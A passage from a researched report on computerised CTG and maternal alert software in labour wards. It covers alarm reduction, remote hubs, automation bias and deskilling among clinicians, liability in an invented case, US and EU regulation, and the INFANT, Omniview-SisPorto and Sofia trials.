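
Every method of reducing alerts risks removing some that matter. The best-documented example is making software wait until an abnormality has persisted before it sends an alert. Leiserowitz and Hedriana describe a comparison of maternal warning systems in 79 women with severe complications and 123 without. The 2014 criteria, which a single reading can meet, flagged 67.1% of the women with complications and 39.8% of the others. A tool that required abnormalities to persist for more than 20 minutes flagged only 11.4% of the women without complications, but it missed most of the women with them, flagging 40.5%.

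The two tools also have different limits, and waiting before alerting makes tighter limits practical. In the recovery-room case, the persistence tool would have triggered because the woman's pulse stayed above 110 and her breathing rate above 24. The 2014 criteria might not have triggered, since their limits are 120 and 30.

Michigan combined several other methods:

- **Tiers of severity.** Less serious findings only changed a colour on the ward display, while the most serious also triggered a page. Somebody has to look at the display to notice the lower tiers.
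- **Looser limits.** Pages for a fast pulse began above 130 instead of 120. A woman whose pulse settles at 125 because she is bleeding would not trigger one.
- **Suppression.** The software sent no pages while women were pushing, when effort raises pulse and blood pressure. The hospital also dropped pages for low oxygen and a slow pulse because most users thought them false. A real fall in oxygen, from a blood clot in the lung for example, would then depend on someone noticing it.
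- **A nurse's check.** The software waited ten minutes before paging the bedside nurse. It paged physicians if a repeat reading confirmed the problem, or if nobody had checked it within 30 minutes.

In the 34 rooms, these measures reduced about 150 qualifying readings a day to 6.3 pages to the obstetric team, a cut of 96%. The nurse's check probably contributed less than the other measures, since across the whole unit nurses received 1,180 pages and obstetric staff still received 947. The Michigan researchers counted pages but did not examine whether the ones not sent would have been useful, and they acknowledge that little is known about the harm from waiting 10 to 30 minutes.

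Whether to suppress repeated alerts is harder to judge. A second alert for the same unchanged pattern may only annoy a nurse who is already treating it, but it may also be the only sign that nobody has responded. The INFANT trial treated repeated alerts as a sign that nobody had responded, and recorded fewer of them when staff could see the software's output. A sensible compromise is to let a nurse pause repeats for a fixed time after examining the woman, and to end the pause early if the readings get worse. No trial on a labour ward seems to have tested this.

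Hospitals can also reduce alarms by measuring healthy women's vital signs less often. After the teaching hospital with 14.3 alarms per patient wrote a guideline for low-risk women, measurements fell by 35% and alarms fell to 10.5 per patient. Severe maternal complications did not change, but they are too rare for a 35-day sample to reveal a modest increase. Nurses' workload scores fell slightly, but the drop could be due to chance.

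Regular audits let a hospital adjust all these settings. Stanford's children's hospital revised its automated maternal alerts after audits in each of three phases, but did not measure the effect on women's health. In general hospital care, one nursing team reviewed its pop-up alerts and raised the share that led to appropriate action from 7.4% to 49.5% in nine months. That share would also rise if the team deleted useful alerts along with useless ones, so an audit needs to examine women who became ill without an alert as well as alerts that nobody acted on.

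### Whether a hub moves the problem

A remote monitoring hub can take some alerts away from bedside nurses, but somebody still has to check them. If one hub nurse had received all 1,180 of Michigan's nurse pages, they would have come every 1.9 hours, compared with every 59 hours for a bedside nurse with two rooms. About six pages in a 12-hour shift might be manageable, but a hub without Michigan's filtering, or with several hospitals to cover, could easily have far more. Moving pages to a hub also helps the bedside nurse less than it might seem, because the ordinary monitors in the room still sound and the hub adds phone calls.

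Watching screens causes a separate kind of fatigue. *The Effects of Display Complexity and Cueing* (Anderson, 2008) gives more detail on the experiment by Scerbo and Abuhamad's team in which volunteers missed more changes as time went on. The 72 undergraduates watched for 48 minutes and found the task stressful. Half received cues that were 83% reliable and half received cues that were 55% reliable, but this made no difference to their performance. On this evidence, more reliable cues do not prevent attention from fading.

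The students were not experienced labour nurses, but they watched for only a fraction of the length of Denver's six-hour blocks. Scerbo and Abuhamad recommend training, a second watcher and shorter spells at the screen, but warn that none of these eliminates lapses. Active work, such as reading charts and joining tracing reviews, may help nurses more than waiting for the next colour change. No hub appears to have published how its nurses' detection rates change over a shift. Hubs could measure this by inserting stored tracings with known problems into a practice display.

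A monitoring hub moves part of the alert burden to staff who have fewer interruptions. This could reduce fatigue overall if the hub filters alerts well and rotates its staff, but nobody has shown that it does.

### When the software is wrong

*Randomised study of human machine collaboration for cardiotocography interpretation during labour*, by Ben M'Barek and colleagues, reports the most relevant experiment on over-reliance. In it, 211 clinicians from 23 countries used the last 45 minutes of real CTG recordings to predict whether a baby's blood pH would be below 7.15. Clinicians could read up to 100 recordings, half of them from acidaemic babies. For a random two-thirds of the recordings, they also saw DeepCTG's risk estimate and the features behind it.

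With the software, correct answers rose from 54.0% to 61.4% and sensitivity rose from 49.3% to 61.7%, without a significant change in specificity. These averages do not show separately what happened when the software was wrong. That can be calculated from the published rates of accuracy and disagreement, after switching back two figures that the published text attaches to the wrong groups.

| | Correct without the software | Correct with the software |
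|---|---|---|
| When DeepCTG was right | 59% | 71% |
| When DeepCTG was wrong | 42% | 38% |

Correct advice raised clinicians' scores much more than incorrect advice lowered them, and the drop from 42% to 38% could be due to chance. Clinicians also showed under-reliance, rejecting a good deal of correct advice. The program alone was right in more than 70% of cases, so they would have scored better by always following it, although nobody could recommend doing that with a program that is wrong more than a quarter of the time.

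The study's design probably limited automation bias, because participants learned the right answer after each case and could see that the program made mistakes. On a ward, clinicians learn the outcome hours later, and treatment may have changed it.

A study of mammograms found far stronger effects. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the study, in which 27 radiologists saw suggestions they thought came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists the figures were 82% and 45%, so experience protected them only partly.

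*System Reliability, Trust, and Complacency in Fetal Heart Rate Monitoring* reports similar evidence from simulated fetal tracings. When the system made only one error, no participant rejected the incorrect alert. Removing false alarms should reduce fatigue, but a more reliable system may leave staff less prepared for its remaining mistakes.

Evidence on whether clinicians over-rely on software when it flags nothing comes from fetal ultrasound. Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues (2026), in *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study*, had 13 physicians read 750 images with and without software from Sonio, where several of the researchers work. With the software, sensitivity rose from 54.2% to 88.5%, and specificity also rose. When the software missed an abnormality, however, the physicians also missed it in 70% of cases. Over-reliance doesn't account for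 all of these misses, because the physicians missed 46% of abnormalities without the software, and the ones the software missed may have been harder to see.

Showing the software's reasons is a popular safeguard, but it has done little in experiments. *Risks of automation in medicine* (Fournel, Feragen and Tolsgaard, 2026) describes a trial in which 457 clinicians diagnosed written cases. Their accuracy fell from 73% to 62% with a biased model, and was 64% when the model also gave explanations. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues gave ten sonographers AI estimates of gestational age, which reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7. Adding explanations reduced it to 14.3 days, which was not a significant further improvement, and some sonographers did worse with explanations. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), kidney specialists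 and obstetricians became more confident with an explanatory AI system, but not significantly more accurate. This is a concern on a labour ward, where a confident clinician may not ask for a second opinion.

### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on software for years may become worse at reading tracings without it. No study appears to have tested this in labour-ward staff, so the evidence is indirect. Fournel and colleagues cite simulator research in which pilots made complex decisions less well with more automation and reported more mind-wandering. They also cite a questionnaire of more than 600 people in which heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. That correlation cannot show whether heavy AI use or weaker critical thinking came first. The pilot research is more persuasive because it observed performance.

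Software can also help train clinicians. Fournel and colleagues describe trainees who met the standard for prenatal ultrasound in fewer training cycles with automated support. Ben M'Barek and colleagues think their program could help with teaching because it gives immediate feedback, and they report that it helped less experienced clinicians most. But these clinicians also most need practice in forming their own judgement. Denver's hub nurses gained much of their long experience before such software existed. If bedside nurses come to leave the tracings to the hub, it is unclear where future hub nurses will learn to read them.

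Stephen Casner, who led the pilot research, thought it would be better if the computer "watched us and chimed in when we do something wrong" than if people served as its backup. On a labour ward, the bedside nurse would then read and grade the tracing at set intervals before seeing the software's assessment, except in an emergency. Hospitals could also have staff read stored tracings every few months with the software switched off. The scores would show whether skills were declining, and staff would regain some of the practice they had lost.

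## Who is responsible for a missed or delayed response

When a baby comes to harm after staff respond late to an alert, the question of who was responsible can mean who had a duty to act at the time, who is legally liable for compensation, or who can fix the cause so that it doesn't happen again. The duty to act depends on each person's role and the hospital's procedures. A nurse may have had a duty to phone, for example, while her employer pays the compensation and the cause was a staffing plan she had no say in.

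### An invented case

A hospital uses alert software and a remote hub. Under its procedure, the hub nurse has five minutes to call the bedside after an alert, and the physician has ten minutes to reach the woman after an urgent call.

| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | Late decelerations begin and variability falls |
| 20 | The bedside nurse turns the woman on her side and stops the oxytocin |
| 30 | The software alerts the hub |
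| 55 | The hub nurse, busy until now with another hospital's alert, calls the bedside nurse |
| 60 | The bedside nurse phones the physician and asks her to come now |
| 90 | The physician arrives after finishing a routine visit to another patient |
| 120 | The baby is born by caesarean and has HIE |

In the United States and England, a negligence claim has four elements. The defendant must have owed the patient a duty of care and breached it by falling below the standard of a reasonably competent person in that role. The breach must have caused the harm, usually on the balance of probabilities, and the harm must be of a kind the law compensates.

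The hub nurse made the call after 25 minutes, but the hospital's rule allowed five. Breaking a hospital's own rule is evidence of negligence but doesn't prove it. A court would ask whether a competent nurse handling two alerts would have made the one-minute call first or asked a colleague to make it.

The bedside nurse's duty began before the phone call, because she had the tracing in front of her throughout. Her treatment at minute 20 was reasonable, but the pattern continued. Experts could disagree about when she should have called the physician, especially as ACOG sets no time limit on watching a Category II tracing.

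The physician has a weak defence because she knew the call was urgent but finished a routine visit before responding. If she had been operating on another patient, attention would shift to whether the hospital had arranged a backup.

The hospital is normally liable for the negligence of its employees, even if its managers did nothing wrong. But many American obstetricians are not hospital employees, so a family may have to sue the physician separately. The hospital can also be negligent in its own right, for example if it assigned a hub nurse more women than she could safely monitor.

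The manufacturer has the strongest defense. Its software issued the alert when the hospital had configured it to, and the hospital chose the 30-minute wait. A claim against the manufacturer would be stronger if the company had recommended that wait without good evidence.

### Whether a faster response would have helped

Suppose experts agree that the permanent injury began at about minute 95. They can rarely be this precise in real cases, but the assumption makes it possible to test each delay.

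| What changes | Birth (minute) | Injury avoided? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 | No |
| The hub nurse calls on time | 100 | No |
| The physician arrives on time | 100 | No |
| Both are on time | 80 | Yes |
| The bedside nurse calls the physician at minute 30 | 90 | Yes |

The hub nurse can argue that a prompt call would not have saved the baby because the physician would still have been late, and the physician can make the same argument about the nurse. If a court accepted both arguments, the family could lose its claims against both, even though each was 20 minutes late. Courts can avoid this result, for example by asking whether each delay contributed substantially to the harm, but the rules vary between countries and between American states. If the hospital employs both, the problem largely disappears because the hospital is legally responsible for both delays.

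The bedside nurse is the only one of the three who could have prevented the injury on her own. She has the clearest causal link to the harm, even though the hub was meant to support her. Her liability still depends on whether waiting past minute 30 was unreasonable.

The hospital has the most power to fix the cause. It could send each alert to the bedside nurse's phone as well as to the hub, add a second hub nurse, or shorten the 30-minute wait and accept more false alarms. None of the three clinicians could make those changes during a shift.

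### The same case with one fact changed

If there was no alert, the bedside nurse and physician still had the same duties. A hub nurse who was supposed to watch every tracing should perhaps have noticed the pattern, but one who was assigned only the tracings that the software flagged has a good defence. Responsibility also depends on why there was no alert. If variability was 7 beats per minute and the hospital's rule required 5 or less, the hospital may be responsible because it chose that limit. If the software labelled late decelerations as early ones, the manufacturer may be at fault, but a single miss does not show that the design was unreasonable, because no program catches every case.

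If somebody had switched the alert off, a court would ask who did it, whether they had the authority and whether they told anyone. A nurse who pauses an alert while treating the woman has made a clinical decision she can explain. A manager who disables a whole type of alert may also have a good reason, as Michigan's hospital did when most users thought its low-oxygen pages were false. The hospital then needs a record of that reason and another way to catch the true cases. The manufacturer could share the blame if one click silenced the alert permanently and no reminder followed.

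If the hub was unstaffed, as it was on about 10% of shifts in Denver, no hub nurse can be at fault. A hospital is unlikely to be negligent just because it has no hub, since most hospitals don't have one. It is more likely to be liable if ward staff relied on the hub and nobody told them it was closed. American courts can hold an organisation liable for carelessly performing a protective task it took on voluntarily, if others relied on the task being done.

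A physician might also override a correct alert. If she examined the woman, read the tracing and decided to wait, a later injury to the baby does not by itself make her decision negligent. In the earlier example, only 1.6% of alerts were true, so a clinician who dismissed every alert would be right more than 98% of the time. But the low rate of true alerts is a defence only for a physician who checked before dismissing the alert. Checking a tracing takes a minute or two, so even a small chance of serious harm justifies it, whereas a caesarean needs much stronger grounds.

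A physician might follow a wrong alert and perform a caesarean on a woman whose baby is well. If the woman then bleeds heavily, the alert is a weak defence because the FDA warns against relying on PeriGen's labels alone. The decision is easier to defend if the physician read the tracing herself and other competent obstetricians would have operated based on it. Liability gives physicians a reason to operate when in doubt, because a baby with brain injury may need compensation for a lifetime of care, while an unnecessary caesarean that heals well rarely leads to a claim.

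### Alert logs as evidence

Alert software can record when a pattern began, when the alert went out, who opened it, and when somebody paused or escalated it. In the invented case, the family could use the log to prove that the hub had a warning at minute 30. The bedside nurse could also use it if it showed that her own screen displayed nothing. If the hub nurse had called at minute 32, a record of that call would be her best defence.

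Logs have weaknesses that either side can exploit. Acknowledging an alert with a click does not prove that the nurse read the tracing. The fetal monitor, the medical record and the phone system may run on different clocks, and an error of six minutes could decide whether a call was late. Late charting can also make a treatment look slower than it was. The defence can make one ignored alert look less damning by showing that there were 60 false alerts in the same week.

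An expert who reruns the tracing years later may get a different result if the manufacturer has since updated the software or the hospital has changed its limits. Hospitals need to keep the software version and settings along with the log, and keep them for a long time, because in England a child injured at birth can usually sue until the age of 21, and there is often no time limit if the injury leaves the child unable to manage their own affairs.

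### CTG in legal claims

ARPA-H said in 2026 that fetal monitoring is a factor in 45% of obstetric litigation in the United States. In one American insurer's data, published in 2018, 40% of obstetric claims alleged mismanaged labour, which includes failing to respond properly to tracings. In ACOG's 2015 survey, 73.6% of the obstetrician-gynaecologists who replied had faced at least one liability claim of any kind in their careers.

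In England, the NHS Litigation Authority reviewed 5,087 maternity claims from 2000 to 2010, worth £3.1 billion. It classed 300 of them (6%) as errors in reading the CTG. These made up about £466 million (15%) of the total value, because a brain-injured child may need decades of care. The Authority's successor, NHS Resolution, examined 50 cerebral palsy claims in 2017 and found errors in fetal heart rate monitoring in 32.

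These figures show that the tracing is often central evidence, which gives hospitals a financial reason to buy alert software whether or not it improves outcomes. They do not measure how often misread tracings injure babies. Nearly all American women in labour have CTG, so lawyers can argue over a tracing in almost any claim about labour, and calling it a factor in a case is a much weaker claim than saying it caused an injury. The studies also leave out families who never sued.

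Neither AI-based CTG alerts nor a remote obstetric hub appears to have been the deciding issue in any published court decision or announced settlement. Few hubs exist and most are new, birth-injury claims take years, and many settlements are confidential. For now, lawyers have to apply general principles of negligence and product liability, and nobody knows how a jury would treat a hub nurse.

### American rules

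Federal law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. In guidance issued in January 2026, the FDA lists four conditions for the exemption. The software must not analyse a medical image or a signal, such as a continuous heart rate, and it must work from ordinary medical information. It must offer clinicians recommendations, not direct them. Clinicians must also be able to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

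CTG alert software fails the first condition because it analyses a signal. The FDA's examples of devices include similar software that uses data from a fetal heart rate monitor and uterine activity sensors to determine when to perform a caesarean.

It is less clear whether alerts for the mother count as devices, since a single blood pressure reading is ordinary medical information. But the FDA also considers software a device if it scans hourly pulse and oxygen readings for deterioration or sounds an alarm for stroke or sepsis. An alert based on the 2014 maternal criteria would probably be a device too, because it is meant to prompt urgent action.

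The FDA says that when a decision is urgent, automation bias increases and a clinician is "unlikely to have sufficient time to independently review the basis" of the software's advice. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, calls this view controversial. Physicians make urgent decisions throughout their practice, and the FDA cites only a 2004 aeronautics paper in support. That is weak evidence, though later experiments with clinicians show that wrong advice can mislead them.

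The 2026 guidance also dropped a line from the 2022 version that excluded time-critical software under the third condition. The FDA's examples still treat such software as a device, according to consultancy Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, so the change is not the relaxation some readers took it to be. The guidance is not legally binding, but it shows where the FDA intends to enforce the law.

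If a product is regulated as a medical device, hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that it may have caused or contributed to, normally within ten working days. Manufacturers have their own reporting duties. The US Supreme Court held in *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996) that FDA clearance based on similarity to an older product does not generally protect the manufacturer from a lawsuit.

Hospital alarm standards come mainly from the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals. From 2016, its alarm safety goal required hospitals to decide which alarms mattered most and to write policies on suitable settings, who could change them or disable alarms, and who had to respond. Hospitals also had to train staff in those policies. The Joint Commission replaced its safety goals with a new set in January 2026, so hospitals need to check how the current manual covers these duties.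 The 2016 goal left response times to each hospital, and the FDA's guidance doesn't set any, so in a lawsuit the response may be judged mainly against the hospital's own policy.

### European rules

The EU's AI Act sets the most detailed duties on human oversight, but they do not yet apply to this software. Makers of a high-risk system will have to design it so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or stop it. Hospitals will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Act does not list time among these needs, although it may be what a nurse with ten other women to watch lacks most. Hospitals will also have to keep the system's logs for at least six months, a minimum that is far too short for birth-injury claims.

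An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties. They now start on 2 August 2028 for AI in medical devices, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case. *EU AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Orrick, gives a final date of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities, which may include public hospitals.

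The duties could change again before they start. The European Commission has proposed moving medical devices to a different part of the AI Act. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would then apply only if the Commission adopted a further act imposing them. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that committee members still want health institutions to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices. This negotiating position is not yet law.

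The European Union's new product liability rules, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), will apply much sooner, covering products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. They explicitly count software as a product. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

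Several provisions matter for alert software:

- If a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", courts must take into account any failure to do so. A family could argue that this describes an alert system. The manufacturer might reply that its product only labels tracings for clinicians, and that nobody is entitled to expect software to catch every case.
- A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence once the claim is plausible. If the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective, although the manufacturer can try to rebut this.
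- A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help a family facing a neural network that no outsider can inspect.
- The manufacturer can be liable for a faulty update, or for failing to supply one needed for safety, while it still controls the software.
- A third party's mistake does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the injured person.

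Suppose that, in the invented case, a software fault delayed the alert by 15 minutes and helped cause the injury, and the hub nurse also responded late. Given the last point, the manufacturer could not reduce the family's compensation by blaming the nurse, though national law might let it recover part of the money from the hospital.

Hospitals can also become manufacturers. The definition includes an organisation that develops a product for its own use, which could cover a hospital that builds its own alert model. A hospital that chooses an alert limit from the vendor's options is much less likely to count, because the vendor has foreseen that change.

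Protection will be uneven at first. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in August that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had written the rules into national law, while twelve other countries had drafts. A family in a country that misses the deadline generally cannot use the directive itself to sue a private company. Software already on the market stays under the older rules unless it is later changed enough to count as a new product.

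### Investigations in the United Kingdom

According to CMS's *Transposition Time*, Northern Ireland also has to adopt the new product liability rules, but the rest of the UK does not. In England, the Maternity and Newborn Safety Investigations programme examines labours at term that end in stillbirth, early death or severe brain injury. Its investigators look for causes and recommend changes, but do not assign blame or liability. They could examine why a hub nurse had too many women to watch, even if no court would find that staffing level negligent.

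Larger reviews have found that problems with CTG often go beyond one person's misreading. Donna Ockenden's review of maternity care at Shrewsbury and Telford, which reported in 2020 and 2022 and covered 1,486 families, found repeated failures to monitor babies properly and to escalate concerns. In her first report, she called for every maternity service to appoint a lead midwife and a lead obstetrician for fetal monitoring. NHS England also expects a second clinician to review a CTG at least hourly. This "fresh eyes" check resembles the work of a hub, but it happens at set times and is done by a colleague who can examine the woman.

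### Blame without control

Lee Health's assurance that nurses "remain in control" describes how hospitals and vendors want the software to work. Critics think such language can leave clinicians with the blame for failures they could not have prevented. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the person nearest an accident a "moral crumple zone" when they take the blame and the system around them stays the same. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

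The argument fits a labour ward quite well. In the invented case, the hub nurse could not treat the woman herself, and the bedside nurse may not have seen the alert. The hospital chose the limits and the staffing, and the manufacturer chose what the screen shows. The log records the clinician's delay to the second, but nothing in the woman's chart shows that a budget meeting left the hub short of a nurse.

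American regulation contains a similar tension. The FDA regulates urgent alerts partly because clinicians may not have time to check the software's reasoning, but it also expects users of PeriGen's software to check the tracing themselves. These positions are partly compatible, because a nurse can read a tracing in a minute without understanding a neural network. But she is then comparing the software's result with her own reading, and if the two differ, she may not be able to tell why. Courts may also be judging physicians on how they read an instrument that ARPA-H, a government agency, considers inadequate.

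The opposing argument is that somebody has to decide, and it should be a person who can examine the patient and notice what the CTG does not show. Weakening the clinician's duty could also make staff less careful, since they could defend any decision that matched the screen. Making the manufacturer responsible for every missed case would give it a strong reason to make the software more sensitive, and nurses would get even more false alarms.

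That is a good reason to leave the decision to operate or wait with the bedside team, but not to hold the team responsible for staffing, alert limits or a faulty update. A physician who ignores an urgent call should be accountable for the delay, and the hospital should be accountable if it assigns one nurse two simultaneous emergencies. Both problems occur in the hypothetical case, and disciplining the hub nurse would still leave the next nurse to handle two alerts with one phone.

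Hospitals can assign much of this responsibility before anyone is hurt. For each type of alert, they can name who must respond, how soon, and who takes over if that person is busy. They can also name the manager who may change the limit, and their contracts can require the vendor to supply logs and explain missed alerts. A nurse who cannot meet the response time then has someone to tell, and once she has reported it, the hospital cannot claim that it didn't know.

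## Randomised trials of computerised alerts in labour

Three published trials have randomly assigned women in labour to CTG with or without computerised alerts. The two large trials, run almost entirely in the UK, found no clear benefit to babies, but a small trial in Bulgaria did find one. These trials deserve more weight than any other evidence on such systems because hospitals often retrain staff when they install alert software, and a simple before-and-after comparison of outcomes cannot separate the two effects.

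### INFANT

The largest trial, INFANT, tested software of the same name made by the British company K2 Medical Systems. *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) analysed data from 46,042 women who gave birth at 24 maternity units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013. Women could join from 35 weeks of pregnancy if their clinicians had decided they needed continuous CTG, which is not routine in the UK. All the units already used Guardian, a K2 system that displays the tracing at the bedside, on central screens or in consultants' offices. For a random half of the women, the INFANT software also graded the tracing.

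The software issued a blue alert for a mild abnormality, yellow for a moderate one and red for a severe one. It gave no advice on what to do next, and staff received no extra training as part of the trial in how to respond to an abnormal tracing.

The main measure, poor neonatal outcome, included stillbirth during labour, death within 28 days, brain injury (encephalopathy) that needed cooling, and a neonatal unit stay of at least 48 hours for a baby who showed signs of compromise at birth. The trial also counted metabolic acidosis, a severe form of acidaemia in which cord-blood pH is below 7.05 and there is a chemical sign of acid build-up in the baby's tissues.

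| Outcome | With alerts | Without alerts | Risk ratio (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any poor neonatal outcome | 172 (0.7%) | 171 (0.7%) | 1.01 (95%: 0.82 to 1.25) |
| – Stillbirth in labour or early death | 7 | 6 | – |
| – Encephalopathy that needed cooling | 18 | 21 | 0.86 (95%: 0.46 to 1.61) |
| – Neonatal unit stay with signs of compromise | 147 | 144 | 1.02 (95%: 0.81 to 1.29) |
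| Metabolic acidosis | 148 | 131 | 1.12 (99%: 0.82 to 1.52) |
| Apgar score below 4 at five minutes | 43 | 65 | 0.67 (99%: 0.40 to 1.11) |
| Caesarean birth | 24.4% | 23.8% | 1.02 (95%: 0.99 to 1.06) |
| Fetal blood sampling | 10.3% | 9.5% | 1.08 (99%: 1.01 to 1.16) |

The main result rules out a fall of more than 18%. The evidence on brain injury is much less precise because only 39 babies in the trial needed cooling. The figures are compatible with alerts halving that number or raising it by 60%.

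Fewer babies in the alert group had very low Apgar scores, which looks encouraging. The difference was just significant at the usual 5% level, but not at the 1% level set for the trial because of its many secondary outcomes. Metabolic acidosis was somewhat more common in the alert group, although about 41% of babies had no usable result for it.

At two years, parents' questionnaires showed no difference in development. The average score was 98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without (adjusted difference 0.63 points, 95% confidence interval −0.98 to 2.25), and four children in each group had cerebral palsy. Of the families approached, only 56% replied. The sample also included only babies who had not had a poor outcome at birth, so it cannot show whether alerts changed later development in the most unwell babies.

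In the alert group, 97.5% of women had at least one alert, about three-quarters had a yellow alert and 10.8% had a red one. Only about 7% of the women with a red alert would have had a baby with a poor outcome even if all 172 such babies had had red alerts, which is unlikely. Philip Steer, an obstetrician and one of the investigators, read 473 tracings that had triggered red alerts and judged 58% of the alerts to be valid. In another 27%, the software had reacted to the mother's pulse.

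After the trial, the researchers ran the software on the stored tracings of women who had laboured without alerts, to find out when alerts would have appeared. Red alerts were equally common in the two groups. Yellow alerts recurred less often when staff could see them, at 0.35 an hour against 0.40. Together with the extra blood sampling, this suggests that staff noticed the alerts and acted on them. Brocklehurst and colleagues think staff may have turned down oxytocin when contractions were too frequent, but have no direct evidence.

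Before the trial, some people worried that midwives would leave women alone more if software monitored the tracing. There was no sign of this, as staff in both groups signed entries in Guardian with a thumbprint about 4.2 times an hour.

*Computerised interpretation of the fetal heart rate during labour* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2018), the investigators' full report to their funder, also found no significant difference in total costs over two years. One of its authors founded K2, another worked there, and both held shares in the company. Such ties would normally raise suspicion of bias towards the product, so they are little reason to doubt a result that went against it.

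### Omniview-SisPorto and the Sofia trial

The second large trial tested Omniview-SisPorto, a program developed at the University of Porto, in five British hospitals. Ayres-de-Campos, Ugwumadu and colleagues (2010) set out the plan in *A randomised clinical trial of intrapartum fetal monitoring with computer analysis*. Unlike the program tested in INFANT, this one came with suggested responses to each type of alert. Staff were to consider treating the cause, watching closely or testing the baby's blood for an orange alert, and treating the cause at once or delivering the baby for a red one. Clinicians could choose to do something else. The university, which employed three of the trial's planners, earned royalties from the program.

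*Central fetal monitoring with and without computer analysis* (Nunes, Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues) reported results for 7,730 women who joined the trial between 2011 and 2014. Metabolic acidosis affected 16 babies (0.40%) in the alert group and 22 (0.58%) in the comparison group, a risk ratio of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 1.31). The groups did not differ significantly in metabolic acidosis, caesareans, low Apgar scores, encephalopathy or deaths.

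This result is inconclusive because the trial was far too small, given how rare acidosis turned out to be. The alerts may have prevented a third of acidosis cases or none. The planners had expected acidosis in 2.8% of the comparison group and hoped to reduce it to 1.8%. With a true rate of 0.58%, they would have needed roughly 35,000 women for an 80% chance of detecting the same proportional fall.

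The third trial took place at one maternity hospital in Sofia. Its software gave a score from 0 to 6 to each of three features, the baby's heart rate, the small fluctuations in it and the decelerations, and added up the scores. Metabolic acidosis affected 5 of 360 babies with the software and 16 of 360 without it, a risk ratio of 0.31 (0.12 to 0.84).

There are good reasons to be cautious about such a remarkable effect. ISRCTN's *A randomised trial to determine whether CTG monitoring with a computerised decision* (2014), an entry in a public trial registry, shows that the researchers registered the trial in October 2014, more than three years after recruitment ended in March 2011. The entry therefore can't show whether they chose their outcomes before seeing the data. The comparison group's acidosis rate, 4.4%, was also several times the rate in either British trial, so the hospital may have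 had more room to improve. With so few cases, different outcomes for a handful of babies could have changed the result.

Campanile, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2018) pooled the three trials in *Intrapartum cardiotocography with and without computer analysis*. They rated the overall risk of bias as low, although staff in all three trials knew which women had alerts. Metabolic acidosis occurred in 169 babies with alerts and the same number without, in groups of almost equal size, so the pooled risk ratio of 0.72 (0.37 to 1.40) is not clear evidence of a benefit.

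The difference arises because a random-effects analysis gives small trials influence far out of proportion to their size when trials disagree as much as these did. The weights below come from applying the review's method to its published counts.

| Trial | Share of women | Acidosis with and without alerts | Approximate weight in pooled result |
|---|---|---|---|
| INFANT | 84% | 148 and 131 | 44% |
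| Omniview-SisPorto | 14% | 16 and 22 | 33% |
| Sofia | 1% | 5 and 16 | 23% |

The pooled figure of 0.72 is weak evidence that alerts help, because almost a quarter of its weight comes from the Sofia trial, which included only about one in 75 of the women. In the other trials, 164 babies in the alert groups and 153 in the comparison groups had acidosis.

### An alert from the baby's ECG

If the heart rate is a poor guide to the baby's oxygen, an alert based on a different signal might work better. One candidate is the fetal electrocardiogram (ECG), the electrical trace of the baby's heartbeat, which a scalp electrode can record. When the heart muscle runs short of oxygen, a part of the trace called the ST segment changes shape. A monitor can flag this change automatically, and the clinician then reads the flag together with the CTG.

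Ayres-de-Campos and colleagues cite a review of the first three trials, in which ECG analysis reduced encephalopathy and operative births, and may have reduced metabolic acidosis. Michael Belfort and colleagues then ran a much larger trial in the United States, published in 2015. They randomly assigned 11,108 women who were more than 36 weeks pregnant. All had the same monitor, but for half of them it hid the ECG analysis and worked as an ordinary heart-rate monitor. Staff who could see the analysis had guidelines on when to act on it.

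The main outcome combined death, a very low Apgar score, seizures, metabolic acidosis, encephalopathy and the need for a breathing tube at birth. It occurred in 52 babies (0.9%) when staff could see the analysis and 40 (0.7%) when they could not, a risk ratio of 1.31 (0.87 to 1.98). Caesarean rates were similar, at 16.9% and 16.2%. A later meta-analysis that Campanile and colleagues cite found no improvement in babies' outcomes from ECG analysis, but found 9% fewer births with forceps or a suction cup.

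ECG analysis also looked promising at first, which is another reason to be wary of the Sofia result. The US trial makes it less likely that the lack of advice fully explains INFANT's result, because the US staff had a different signal and instructions for using it, and babies still did no better.

### Why the alerts made no difference

The same midwives and doctors cared for both groups in INFANT. A midwife who saw the software flag reduced variability in one labour might recognise it unaided in the next, so women without alerts would benefit too and the trial would underestimate the software's effect. Brocklehurst and colleagues foresaw this objection when they planned the trial. They reply that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns, which training cannot fix, so these clinicians would still have done better with live alerts than without them. This assumption about clinicians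 is plausible, but it is not a result of the trial.

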